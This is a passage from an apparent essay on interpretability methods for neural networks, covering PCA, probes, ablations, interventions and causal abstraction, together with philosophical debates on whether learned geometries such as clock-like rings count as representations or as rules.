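|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
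| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

### Plots of main components

PCA arranges these four cases in a row by the number of 1s in the input, and the direction of the row accounts for 99.3% of the variation. The network doesn't use the method this plot suggests, which is to count the 1s and then check whether there is exactly one. Its output depends only on the two neurons that account for the remaining 0.7%, and not on neuron 3.

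The plot misleads because activity can vary a lot along a direction without affecting the output. PCA is still a good source of hypotheses, and researchers have used it on neural networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions that Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the hidden activity of a recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

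### Probes

A linear probe can read the number of 1s from the made-up network perfectly, by dividing the activity of neuron 3 by 10. The information is therefore present, but the network does not use it. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. Neuroscientists have a similar debate about brains. The LessWrong post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* connects the two under the heading "Decodability is not function".

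A probe can also find information that the network never computed. Suppose a layer copies two binary inputs, and a researcher trains a probe on that layer to report whether they differ. A linear probe fails, because no straight line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe with a few hidden neurons succeeds, but only because it has learned to compare the inputs itself. Testing it on held-out examples doesn't show whether the network or the probe made the comparison, since a probe that has learned to compare the inputs will get new examples right too.

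Even a linear probe can fit meaningless labels if the embeddings have enough coordinates. Nanda and colleagues' network had 113 number embeddings with 128 coordinates each. Unless those embeddings line up in some special way, a linear probe can separate them into any two groups, including random ones. Held-out examples do help here, because a random grouping has no pattern that would carry over to them.

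Two further controls make a probe's score easier to interpret. Researchers can train the same probe on shuffled labels, as Shai and colleagues did with belief states, to see how much the probe can memorise. They can also apply the probe to a network with random weights. An untrained network's activations contain plenty of information about the input, so a probe that does equally well there gives little evidence about what training added.

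A low score is ambiguous too, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels, as happened with the Othello board.

### Ablations

Removing neuron 3 from the made-up network changes no answers, while removing neuron 1 makes it wrong for the inputs 1 and 0. An ablation can therefore reveal a shape that the network displays but doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues ran this kind of test when they removed frequencies.

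An ablation can damage a network's performance without removing any information about the input. If a neuron's activity is always 5, it carries no information about the input, but later layers may rely on that constant. Setting it to 0 could then ruin every answer. Researchers often set the activity to its average instead, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation.

An ablation can also miss a component that the network uses. Suppose two neurons each raise the right answer's logit by 3, and nothing else distinguishes that answer from the other candidates. If either neuron is removed, the right answer's logit is still 3 higher than the others, so the network still chooses it. The network loses its preference for the right answer only when both are removed.

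An ablation that harms performance does not show that the arrangement of the points matters. If a network stores the twelve hours as points in a plane, removing the plane makes the hours indistinguishable, whether they formed a ring or were scattered at random. To test whether the network uses the ring, researchers have to move points within the plane and predict how the output will change.

### Interventions with a predicted result

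Goodfire ran this kind of test in its experiment with the car in a valley. If later layers use the curve to determine the car's position, then moving an activation along the curve should move the car along the hill, and it did.

Moving in a straight line between two activations is a more common way to steer a network, but here it garbled the image or made the car jump. On a clock face, a straight line from 12 to 6 passes through the centre, which is equally far from every hour. The car's network had similar gaps between parts of its curve, and crossing them garbled the image. When the line met another part of the curve, the car jumped to the place that corresponded to that part.

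The jumps are strong evidence because they show that the position on the curve determined the image even when the activation reached that position by a different route. The garbled images are weaker evidence because a network may fail on any activity unlike that produced in training, regardless of how it uses the curve.

The smooth movement along the curve also distinguishes the car's network from Llama, which arranges the weekdays in a ring. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that Llama uses the positions between days.

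Interventions can give false positives as well. Suppose that one unit has the value 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but later layers ignore it. A second unit can strongly affect the answer, but in normal use its value is always 0. A researcher chooses the direction halfway between the two units' axes and shifts A's activity along it until A and B have the same position in that direction. This changes A's values on the two units from (1, 0) to (0, −1). If later layers respond to the new −1 by giving B's answer, the test appears to have found where the network stores the difference between A and B, even though the network normally uses neither unit to distinguish them.

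One safeguard is to check that the altered activity resembles activity the network produces by itself. Moving the activity along the car's curve keeps it close to what real images produce. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge Llama's circles tenfold to change its answers, which makes their result harder to interpret.

A successful prediction also has to distinguish between rival explanations, which Stander and colleagues' interventions on their permutation networks failed to do.

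### The same answers from a different shape

Even a perfect set of interventions can leave the exact shape undetermined. Suppose a network places the twelve hours on a circle of radius 1. It then scores each candidate hour by multiplying the horizontal coordinate by the cosine of the candidate's angle, multiplying the vertical coordinate by the sine, and adding the results. Hour 2 is at 60°, so its coordinates are (0.50, 0.87). Candidate 1 is at 30°, so its reading weights are (0.87, 0.50) and its score is 0.43 + 0.43, or about 0.87.

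Now stretch the circle tenfold along the horizontal axis and divide the horizontal reading weights by 10. Hour 2 moves to (5.00, 0.87), and the weights for candidate 1 become (0.087, 0.50). The two products are still 0.43 each. The same cancellation happens for every hour and every candidate, so all the scores and answers stay the same. The distances do not:

| Pair of hours | Angles | Distance on the circle | Distance after stretching |
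|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 90° and 270° | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 60° and 90° | 0.52 | 5.00 |
| 12 and 6 | 0° and 180° | 2.00 | 20.00 |

In the stretched version, 3 o'clock is closer to 9 o'clock than to 2 o'clock. Probes and interventions can't distinguish the two versions either, if researchers rescale the probes and interventions to match the stretch. Moving from the position of 2 to the position of 3 has the same effect on the scores in both versions, and the hours keep their order around the loop. These tests don't establish claims about distance, such as that the hours are evenly spaced or that similar hours lie close together.

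Training with weight decay does favour the circle, however. On the circle, the squares of the twelve hours' coordinates add up to 12, as do the squares of the reading weights, for a total of 24. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of 10 raises the total to about 612, with 606 from the coordinates and 6.06 from the reading weights. Even doubling the axis raises it to 37.5. Because all these versions fit the examples equally well, weight decay can move the network from one to another without increasing the error until it reaches the circle, as in Musat's account of grokking.

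The circle in this example is therefore partly a product of the penalty. The problem limits which scores the network can use, and the penalty determines how much the coordinates and the reading weights each contribute to those scores. If the penalty applied only to the reading weights, it would favour stretching both axes without limit and would not keep them equal.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study this freedom more generally. A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every possible input. They prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of these symmetries affects the hidden activity in just three ways: by adding features, duplicating them or rescaling them. (A feature here is one neuron's activity across all the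 inputs.)

They measured geometry with a similarity matrix. Each entry compares two inputs by multiplying the activities they produce in each neuron and adding up the products. In the made-up network above, neurons 1 and 2 alone give the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) a similarity of 0. Including neuron 3 raises it to 100, although this neuron has no effect on the output.

Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU neurons to decide whether two inputs differ. Starting from different random weights, the networks learned six distinct solutions in two families. Both families solved the task, but they gave different outputs for inputs between the training examples, and their similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated.

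They then showed how a network from one family could look like one from the other. They added a neuron that had no effect on the output, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The features the function needed still had almost no correlation with the other family's geometry, but the added features matched it almost perfectly and pulled the overall similarity matrix towards it. Conversely, networks with different functions can have highly correlated matrices.

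The more spare neurons a network has, the more its internal geometry can vary without changing the function it computes. This freedom shrinks if training or some other criterion favors some of these equivalent networks over others. Theiss and colleagues establish conditions under which choosing the smallest weights leaves only one geometry, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the function.

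In the made-up network, neuron 3 has input weights of 10 and 10, which add 200 to the sum of squared weights but contribute nothing to the answers, so weight decay would shrink them toward zero. For a useful ReLU neuron, doubling the input weights and halving the output weights leaves its contribution unchanged. The sum of squares is smallest when the two sets of weights are equally large, so a neuron that contributes more to the output will also tend to be more active.

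A clean geometry is more informative in a network trained for a long time with weight decay than in one trained without it. But training may stop before the weights reach their smallest size, and the theory behind this claim covers networks with a single hidden layer, not language models. It is safest to compare geometries from networks trained under similar conditions.

### When a mapping can find any algorithm

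Causal abstraction is one way to test whether a network follows a whole algorithm, not only whether it uses one quantity. Researchers map the algorithm's intermediate quantities to the network's activity. They then change a quantity in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same answer.

If the mapping between a network's activity and a proposed calculation is flexible enough, the network can appear to use that calculation when it doesn't. Suppose a network has memorised all 144 sums on the clock as a table, with a different pattern of activity for each pair of hours. A researcher wants to show that it adds the two hours and subtracts 12 when the total exceeds 12. A sufficiently flexible mapping can label each of the 144 patterns with its total, such as 14 for 8 + 6. To "change the total to 7", the researcher replaces the pattern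 for 8 + 6 with the pattern for 3 + 4, and the network answers 7, as predicted. The network will pass every such test, although it never computes a total.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a mapping of unlimited complexity can match any algorithm to any network. It also reports perfect matching scores on a language task for models that had random weights and could not do the task.

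Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which can select directions but can't relabel every pattern separately. However, that restriction assumes that networks store quantities linearly, which the proof doesn't justify. Goodfire's curve is a compromise. It can bend to follow the embeddings, but because it is smooth, it has far less freedom than a table that assigns a separate label to each image.

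More than one explanation can pass the tests even without such extreme mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined small networks that compute simple logical functions, for which they could list all the candidate explanations. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and different interpretations of a single circuit. They also found that different algorithms matched the same network and that one algorithm could match different parts of its activity.

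Researchers can make such false matches less likely by fitting the mapping on some inputs and testing it on others. For example, a mapping that relabels 96 of the clock's sums one by one has no labels for the other 48. Researchers can also try to match the same network to a wrong algorithm, or the same algorithm to a random network. If these matches succeed too, the mapping is too flexible to be informative. Reporting how the score changes with the mapping's complexity also helps, though there is no accepted rule for how much complexity is too much.

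Another safeguard is to explain the weights well enough to prove how accurate the network is, as Wu and colleagues did for some of their permutation networks. A mapping that only relabels activity would not help with that proof.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to predict and control a network, any explanation that reliably allows this may be enough. This is reasonable when the alternatives are equivalent, such as describing a rotation by its angle or by its matrix. It is less satisfactory when they lead to different predictions for untested inputs or changes to the network. Barez and colleagues report wider calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable.

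### Are single neurons the natural units?

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to measure. Many language-model studies assume that single neurons are hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful directions.

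In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He thinks most other neurons with mixed responses gain related meanings as they develop. One language neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

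In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The poles seem to be the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The 90% comes from a different model, and the blog thezvi warns against reading the results as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

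Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of addition modulo 113, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. He also doubts that researchers can guarantee that they have fully explained what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might have an entirely different role when another neuron is also active.

Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers need no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to describe a calculation. The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Cammarata is one of its authors, so it isn't an independent check.

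Neurons have one clear advantage over directions found by PCA or a probe. They are set by the network's design rather than chosen by a researcher, because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But a neuron that is easy to interpret may be only a small part of the calculation. In modular addition, a neuron that responds to a single frequency is easy to describe, but the answer also depends on how the phases of many such neurons are spread, which can't be seen from any one neuron.

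Goodfire, where Cammarata works, makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders. Its researchers found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The automatic labels for the autoencoder features along this curve included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and statistical terms related to "correlation". These labels describe small stretches of the curve without mentioning rhyme.

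## Is a matching structure enough to count as representing the problem?

Many philosophers of mind hold that an internal state represents something partly because of a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things in the problem. For example, if twelve points in a network's activation space form a ring, and a researcher can match them to the hours of a clock, that match would count toward the ring representing the hours. The standard objection is that structural correspondences are everywhere, so finding one proves little. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts this objection and asks what else a network would need to represent something.

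### Any twelve things can form a clock

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but not its qualities. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that knowing only the structure amounts to knowing almost nothing. In Russell's sense, two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners are.

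Newman imagines four people. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs are strangers. Their acquaintances form a ring, which is a real fact about them. But *some* relation arranges any four people in a ring, because we can pick four suitable pairs and call them related. If we know just that such a relation exists, we therefore know only that there are enough people.

The same method finds a matching structure in a network that has learned nothing. If we label twelve random embeddings 1 to 12 in any order, and call two of them neighbours when their labels are an hour apart, the embeddings form a ring that matches the clock perfectly. There are 19,958,400 possible rings (11 × 10 × … × 1, divided by 2 because direction doesn't matter), and the definition of neighbours gives no reason to prefer one over another.

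Newman shows that the problem remains even if we exclude relations like this one for being only lists of pairs. He calls such relations fictitious. Once the objects have names, facts about the names supply relations that are more than lists, such as "denoted by letters of different alphabets". Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, show that this strategy is perfectly general. Russell would therefore have had to separate important relations from trivial ones, but he couldn't, because he claimed to know only which things the relations connect.

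Using geometry is safer than using labels only if the researcher doesn't fit the geometry to the expected answer. A linear probe can fit random labels, and similarly, some linear map will almost always place twelve random embeddings of 128 numbers each exactly on a clock face, in any order.

Newman's own remedy is to specify the relation before looking for a match. If the relation is ordinary distance in activation space, the match can fail. Among random embeddings, the two nearest neighbours of 3 o'clock are 2 and 4 only once in 55 times. Finding a ring in these distances therefore gives us real information about the network.

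The same calculation helps to judge rings that researchers find by searching. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of dictionary vectors from GPT-2. Even if every group had contained all twelve months in a ring, the months would have been in calendar order by chance in at least one group in only about 1 in 20,000 such searches. Seven weekdays can form only 360 rings, so a ring of weekdays is much more likely to be in order by chance.

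Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, limit the freedom of the mapping in a scientific setting. They studied whether vision models represent the physical state of tropical cyclones in satellite images. Their definition of a structural match is

z = Ay + ε

where z is the model's activity, y contains physical quantities such as the storm's central pressure, and ε is a small error. The map A must be linear and the same for weak and strong storms. The models they tested failed this requirement for intense storms. Cyclones with central pressures of 905 and 915 hectopascals look almost identical from above, and the models gave them similar activity. The same models did well on data from a meteorological agency left out of training, so good predictions on new data did not guarantee the match. Yao and colleagues also treat a structural match as necessary but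 not sufficient for what they call scientific alignment.

### What similarity leaves out

Even if the match between a network's internal structure and a problem can't be luck, the structure may not represent the problem. In *Scientific representation*, Suárez (2003) argues against theories that reduce representation in science to similarity or to isomorphism (an exact structural match). Two of the arguments apply directly to networks.

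One objection to counting a matching structure as a representation is that similarity is symmetric, while representation is not. If the ring in a network resembles a clock face, the clock face resembles the ring equally, yet the clock doesn't represent the network. Two networks trained separately on the same sums may also contain nearly identical rings, though neither ring represents the other.

The other argument is that a representation can contain errors. A street map with two streets swapped is still a map of the city, although a bad one. It wouldn't be if an exact match were what made it a map of the city. If a network's ring has 3 and 4 swapped, then on the isomorphism theory the ring either doesn't represent the hours at all or represents them perfectly under a different labelling, so the network can't be wrong about 3 o'clock.

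These arguments leave similarity a smaller role. Suárez distinguishes the means by which people represent something from what makes it a representation, and accepts that similarity is a common means. In a later paper, Suárez argues that we should ask what makes a graph of a bridge a representation of the bridge at all before asking how accurate it is.

Part of Suárez's answer for scientific models is that scientists have purposes, which the similarity theories leave out. That answer doesn't help much with networks. If the ring stands for the hours only because a researcher reads it that way, the representation is the researcher's and doesn't explain how the network gets its answers.

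*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes two senses of representation. In the relational sense, a model represents a target because the two correspond in some way. In the functional sense, an internal state represents something because of its effects on behaviour. A ring that appears in a plot may be enough for relational representation, but the causal claim about networks requires functional representation.

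### Meaning as position in a state space

An earlier philosophical dispute about neural networks raised the same problem. Paul Churchland held that a concept's meaning is its position in a state space, which for a network is its activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what makes positions in two networks comparable. If one network has six units in a layer and another has 128, no position in the first is also a position in the second. Equal numbers of units don't solve this, because unit 1 in one network may respond to what unit 5 responds to in the other. Matching the units by what they mean assumes the meanings that the theory was supposed to explain.

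Laakso and Cottrell (2000) addressed this by comparing the distances between activations instead of their positions. In their method, we give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and check whether the two lists of distances agree. If the inputs are the twelve hours, each network has 66 distances regardless of how many units it has, and renumbering the units doesn't change them.

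This makes different spaces comparable, but having similar distances is not the same as doing similar calculations. Suppose two networks both add hours by rotation, one on a circle of frequency 1 and the other on a circle of frequency 5. Both can get all 144 sums right by the same method. If both circles have radius 1, the hours 12 and 1 are 0.52 apart in the first network and 1.93 apart in the second. Across all 66 pairs of hours, the two sets of distances have a correlation of about −0.32. Stretching a circle, as in the earlier example, can also change the distances without changing any answer.

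The distances between points also don't determine what the points represent. If twelve points representing the hours are evenly spaced on a ring, shifting every label by one hour leaves all 66 distances unchanged, and so does reversing their order. There are 24 labellings that fit equally well. Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids this problem by giving both networks the same inputs, which determines which points to compare. But then connecting a point to 3 o'clock requires the inputs as well as the positions, so Churchland's critics can fairly say that meaning needs something besides geometry.

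### A structure that the system uses

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives the main reply to the objection that structural correspondences are too easy to find. Shea argues that a structural correspondence helps make something a representation only if the system exploits the correspondence in doing its task. Williams divides this requirement into two.

For a matching structure to count as a representation, the system must first be causally sensitive to the relation among its internal states. Shea imagines that a person's neurons differ slightly in colour and that their shades happen to mirror some relation among things in the person's surroundings. The shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

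The correspondence must also help to explain the system's success. Williams imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might respond to the distances between its own activity patterns, but their match with the asteroids would not help explain how well the frog catches flies.

Place cells in rat brains are the best-known candidate for passing both tests. Each cell is most active when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places tend to be active together. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running through this network of cells while the animal is not moving along the route. The plan works in these models because relations among the cells match relations among the places.

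Russell had no criterion for which relations among unperceived events were important. Shea's requirement supplies one, and researchers can apply it to a network by testing which relations among activations affect the later layers. An angle on a learned circle may affect those layers, but the millions of rings that one can draw by labelling random embeddings do not.

The philosopher William Ramsey makes a related demand, that calling something a representation should explain something. A state doesn't qualify just because it responds selectively to one kind of thing. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) repeats his example of skin, which darkens in the sun but does not represent the sun. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes his complaint that researchers now apply the word to anything that causally connects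 a network's input to its output. Random embeddings would count as representations under that usage.

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up under small changes in conditions.
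- The state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The first condition is too weak by itself. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available where it was printed. A person navigating with the map uses only the information about the streets, so on this account the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Yetman disagrees with Shea about whether a representation has to lead to success. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. This is a good reason not to require every use of a representation to succeed. But the map got its content from the people who made it. Nobody gave a ring in a network its content in this way, and without some standard of success it is hard to say which of the ring's many correspondences matters.

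### Criteria for language models

Harding turned similar ideas into tests in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Harding measures information as mutual information:

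I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity h is known. For twelve equally likely hours, H(Z) is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. If every hour has its own embedding, no uncertainty remains and the embeddings carry all 3.58 bits, whether they are random or form a perfect ring. Mutual information is symmetric, as Yetman points out, so it can't explain by itself why the activity is about the hour rather than the reverse. In practice, Harding tests for information by checking whether a probe succeeds on held-out inputs.

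To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes reducing how much a set of plausible probes can read about that property while leaving everything else unchanged. If the network then performs worse, it uses the information. Which probes count as plausible is an open question, though Harding tentatively suggests preferring linear and small ones.

A network can encode information and use it without arranging it in any particular shape. For example, a network that looked up the 144 sums in a table could identify each hour by a random embedding. Erasing that information would ruin its answers, so the network would pass both tests for representing *which hour* it had received. The claim that a network represents the hours using a ring is stronger, because it also requires later layers to respond to relations around the ring.

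Williams points out this gap in work that edits facts in language models. Tracing the effects of individual activations does not test sensitivity to the relations between them. He finds evidence from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) more relevant. They took a vector that helped a model get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other questions. This often moved the model towards the right capital for a different country, such as Beijing for China. It had no effect in 37% of cases, so the relation is at best part of the mechanism.

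### Why room for error matters

Harding's third criterion answers Suárez's objection about error. Suppose the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, the network's activity for "waltzes" misrepresents the word if later layers process that activity as they would for a verb. The standard of correctness comes from how the network uses the activity in its task, so the activity can be mistaken and still be about the word.

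If the network misrepresented an hour on the clock, its errors would follow a distinctive pattern. For example, if 8 sat at the position of 9, 8 + 6 would give 3 instead of 2, and adding 8 to any other hour except itself would also give an answer one hour too late. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such orderly mistakes, so finding them would be good evidence that the network treats one hour as another.

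Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of misrepresentation should be a separate requirement for representation. Ramstead and colleagues list it among the well-accepted constraints on any theory. Yetman's four conditions do not include it, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that simply equating representation with information in Fred Dretske's sense, where a state can carry only true information, would rule out misrepresentation. The criterion is worth keeping for claims about geometry because it leads to a distinctive prediction. If the geometry represents the hours, a small displacement should produce answers that are one hour out. A lookup table with random embeddings gives no reason to expect such errors, since no hour in it is "next to" another.

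### The addition circle and an observed circle of months

These arguments suggest four conditions. The researcher should fix the relation before looking for a match, later layers should respond to that relation, the match should help explain the network's success, and a misplaced point should lead to a particular error. The table applies them to the addition circles that Nanda and colleagues analysed and to the circle of months that Engels and colleagues plotted in GPT-2.

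| Condition | Addition modulo 113 | Months in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relation fixed in advance | Largely: 56 possible frequencies | Largely: calendar order |
| Later layers respond to it | Strong evidence | The plot does not show this |
| The match explains success | Strong evidence | Not for date arithmetic |
| A misplaced point gives a particular error | The formula predicts it | The plot does not show this |

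Nanda and colleagues chose the frequencies after looking at the network, but they had only 56 to choose from, far fewer than the number of ways to order 113 numbers. Their ablations showed that the answers depend on the circles. When they made the logits follow the trigonometric formula exactly, the loss fell. This resembles the test of success that Williams recommends, which is to tighten a correspondence and check whether performance improves. But they made this change at the output, so the improvement is weaker evidence about the circles in the embeddings. The ablations also didn't move one number to another's position, which would test the last condition directly.

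The circle in GPT-2 meets only the first condition. GPT-2 fails at date arithmetic, so the circle cannot explain an ability to do it. The model might still use the circle to predict words in ordinary text, but the plot gives no evidence either way.

Interventions on larger models strengthen the case that a matching structure represents the problem, but only for some relations. Engels and colleagues' intervention on Mistral 7B showed that later layers use a day's position on a circle to identify the day. But Llama-3.1-8B, which adds months as ordinary numbers, can represent August without representing "six months later" as half a turn. A system may use one relation in a structure and ignore the rest, so each relation needs its own evidence.

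### The calendar or the text?

A circle of months could also pass these tests without settling what it corresponds to. Williams warns that a structure may match the world as a side effect of matching something else. The months form a ring in the calendar, but word statistics also arrange them roughly in a ring, so a model that uses the statistical ring will seem to contain the calendar's.

The underlying worry is that models trained only on text have no contact with the things words stand for. Bender and Koller (2020) illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people. It can predict what one of them would write about coconuts without ever having encountered one. Williams argues that this doesn't settle the matter, since a model's correspondence with the world could still explain why its text succeeds.

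What counts as success depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone knew. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by writing "Warsaw", because people would still write it. Training on human ratings can change this, since raters may mark an answer down for being false. Williams therefore thinks we have more reason to expect correspondences with the world in models trained on such ratings. But a model trained only to predict text might also represent the facts while computing a probable continuation.

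Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model represents the structure of the world or the structure of the text. Researchers would move the model's activations closer to each structure in turn and compare the effects on performance. The test works only where the two structures differ. For example, text may link Australia more strongly with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

Weekdays are a possible test case, because they are evenly spaced in the calendar but not in Llama-3.1-8B's representations. Researchers could shift those representations towards even spacing, or towards the spacing that word statistics predict, and see which helps the model more. If neither made a difference, the model would not be using the exact spacing. That seems quite possible, since Gupta and colleagues found no sign that Llama uses positions between the days.

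Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment with cities. When they moved activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true latitude and longitude, two language models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations towards those values helped only slightly. As Williams notes, they didn't compare these effects with those of changing how well the activations matched word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

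The addition circle is also ambiguous, but less so. Using the ring for addition leaves only two of its 24 labellings, the original and its mirror image, because 12 is the only hour that changes nothing when added to another. With its symbols renamed, the addition table also describes multiplication modulo 13. A network trained on this table can represent the structure that the two problems share, but nothing in its training makes the symbols stand for hours.

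### Does the word "representation" explain anything?

Some philosophers would not attribute content to a network's states even where the network clearly uses a structure. Ramstead and colleagues describe an argument that researchers infer what a state represents from what they already know about the task, so the account of the task provides the explanation and the content is only an "informal gloss". Ramstead and colleagues themselves keep representations as useful fictions, but give their content a mathematical basis.

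This argument has some force for modular addition. The weights and the trigonometric identities are enough to explain every answer, without saying that a circle represents numbers. Yetman replies that representations give a single explanation of behaviour across many conditions. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder by different movements on different days, and its goal explains them all. Similarly, saying that the network adds the angles for a and b explains its answers for every pair of numbers, while a list of the multiplications for each pair would not show what the calculations have in common.

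The two sides differ little over addition, because both take the content to be mathematical. They differ more over the months, because the claim that a circle represents the calendar is about the world outside the text, and the mathematics of the circle alone does not support it.

Yetman thinks philosophers are coming to agree that representations are useful for explaining language models. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, examined what machine-learning papers assume about the structures they discuss. Structural realism holds that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealism holds that people impose them to organise and predict experience. Culcu classified three of five papers as idealist and none as realist, and concluded that the field overwhelmingly treats networks as tools that construct useful representations.

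Five papers can't support such a broad conclusion. If 30% of papers were realist, a random sample of five would still contain none about 17% of the time. Culcu's sample wasn't random, since one person chose the papers partly because they were easy to follow. That person also classified them alone. The study also concerns what researchers assume, which isn't evidence of whether a particular network exploits a particular structure.

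Duede accepts that deep learning models represent their targets as a whole, but argues that the evidence does not justify a general belief that their units and layers represent individual aspects of those targets. The addition network is a clear exception, since fitted waves could replace most of its neurons. For language models, Cammarata's audit of single neurons would be evidence against Duede's view if it held up. But to the extent that its labels rest on which inputs activate a neuron, they meet only Harding's criterion of information and do not test whether the network uses that information.

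## Is a learned geometry an alternative to a rule, or a rule in another form?

If a network represents the hours as a ring and uses the ring to add them, someone could argue that the ring is itself the rule for adding hours. Whether that is right depends on what counts as having a rule.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's work to distinguish three ways a system can relate to a rule. A system conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, however it gets them. It has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and retrieves it to work out an answer. It has tacit knowledge if it stores no such statement but has an internal structure that guides its answers as the rule describes.

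A table of all 144 sums on the clock conforms to the rule for adding hours. In a program, the line "add the two numbers and subtract 12 if the total exceeds 12" is explicit knowledge of that rule. The learned circle may be tacit knowledge of it.

The claim that a network has learned a geometry and not a rule is false if having a rule only means conforming to it, since a network that gets every sum right conforms to the rule for addition. The claim is true if a rule has to be stored as a statement, because the addition networks have no part that reads statements. The dispute is about tacit knowledge, meaning whether a network can have a rule without storing a statement of it.

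Conformity to a rule also explains little, because the same answers can fit more than one rule. Budding imagines a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils, until someone shows it an animal with only one of these features. No such test is possible on the clock, because "subtract 12" and "add the angles" give the same answer to every sum.

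### The past-tense network

Much of the dispute about networks and rules has concerned English verbs. Young children who already say "went" often start saying "goed", and they tend to turn an invented verb such as "rick" into "ricked". Many researchers took this as evidence that children acquire a rule for the past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), trained a network that behaves similarly. They compare the network to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another. A rule can describe this pattern even though the rule isn't written anywhere in the wax.

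Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units, each connected to all 460 output units, and no hidden layer. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain kind. The network first learned ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes, the researchers added 410 verbs, most of them regular, which reduced the share of irregular verbs to 20%. For about the next 20 passes, the network favoured forms like "gived" for the common irregular verbs. It then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

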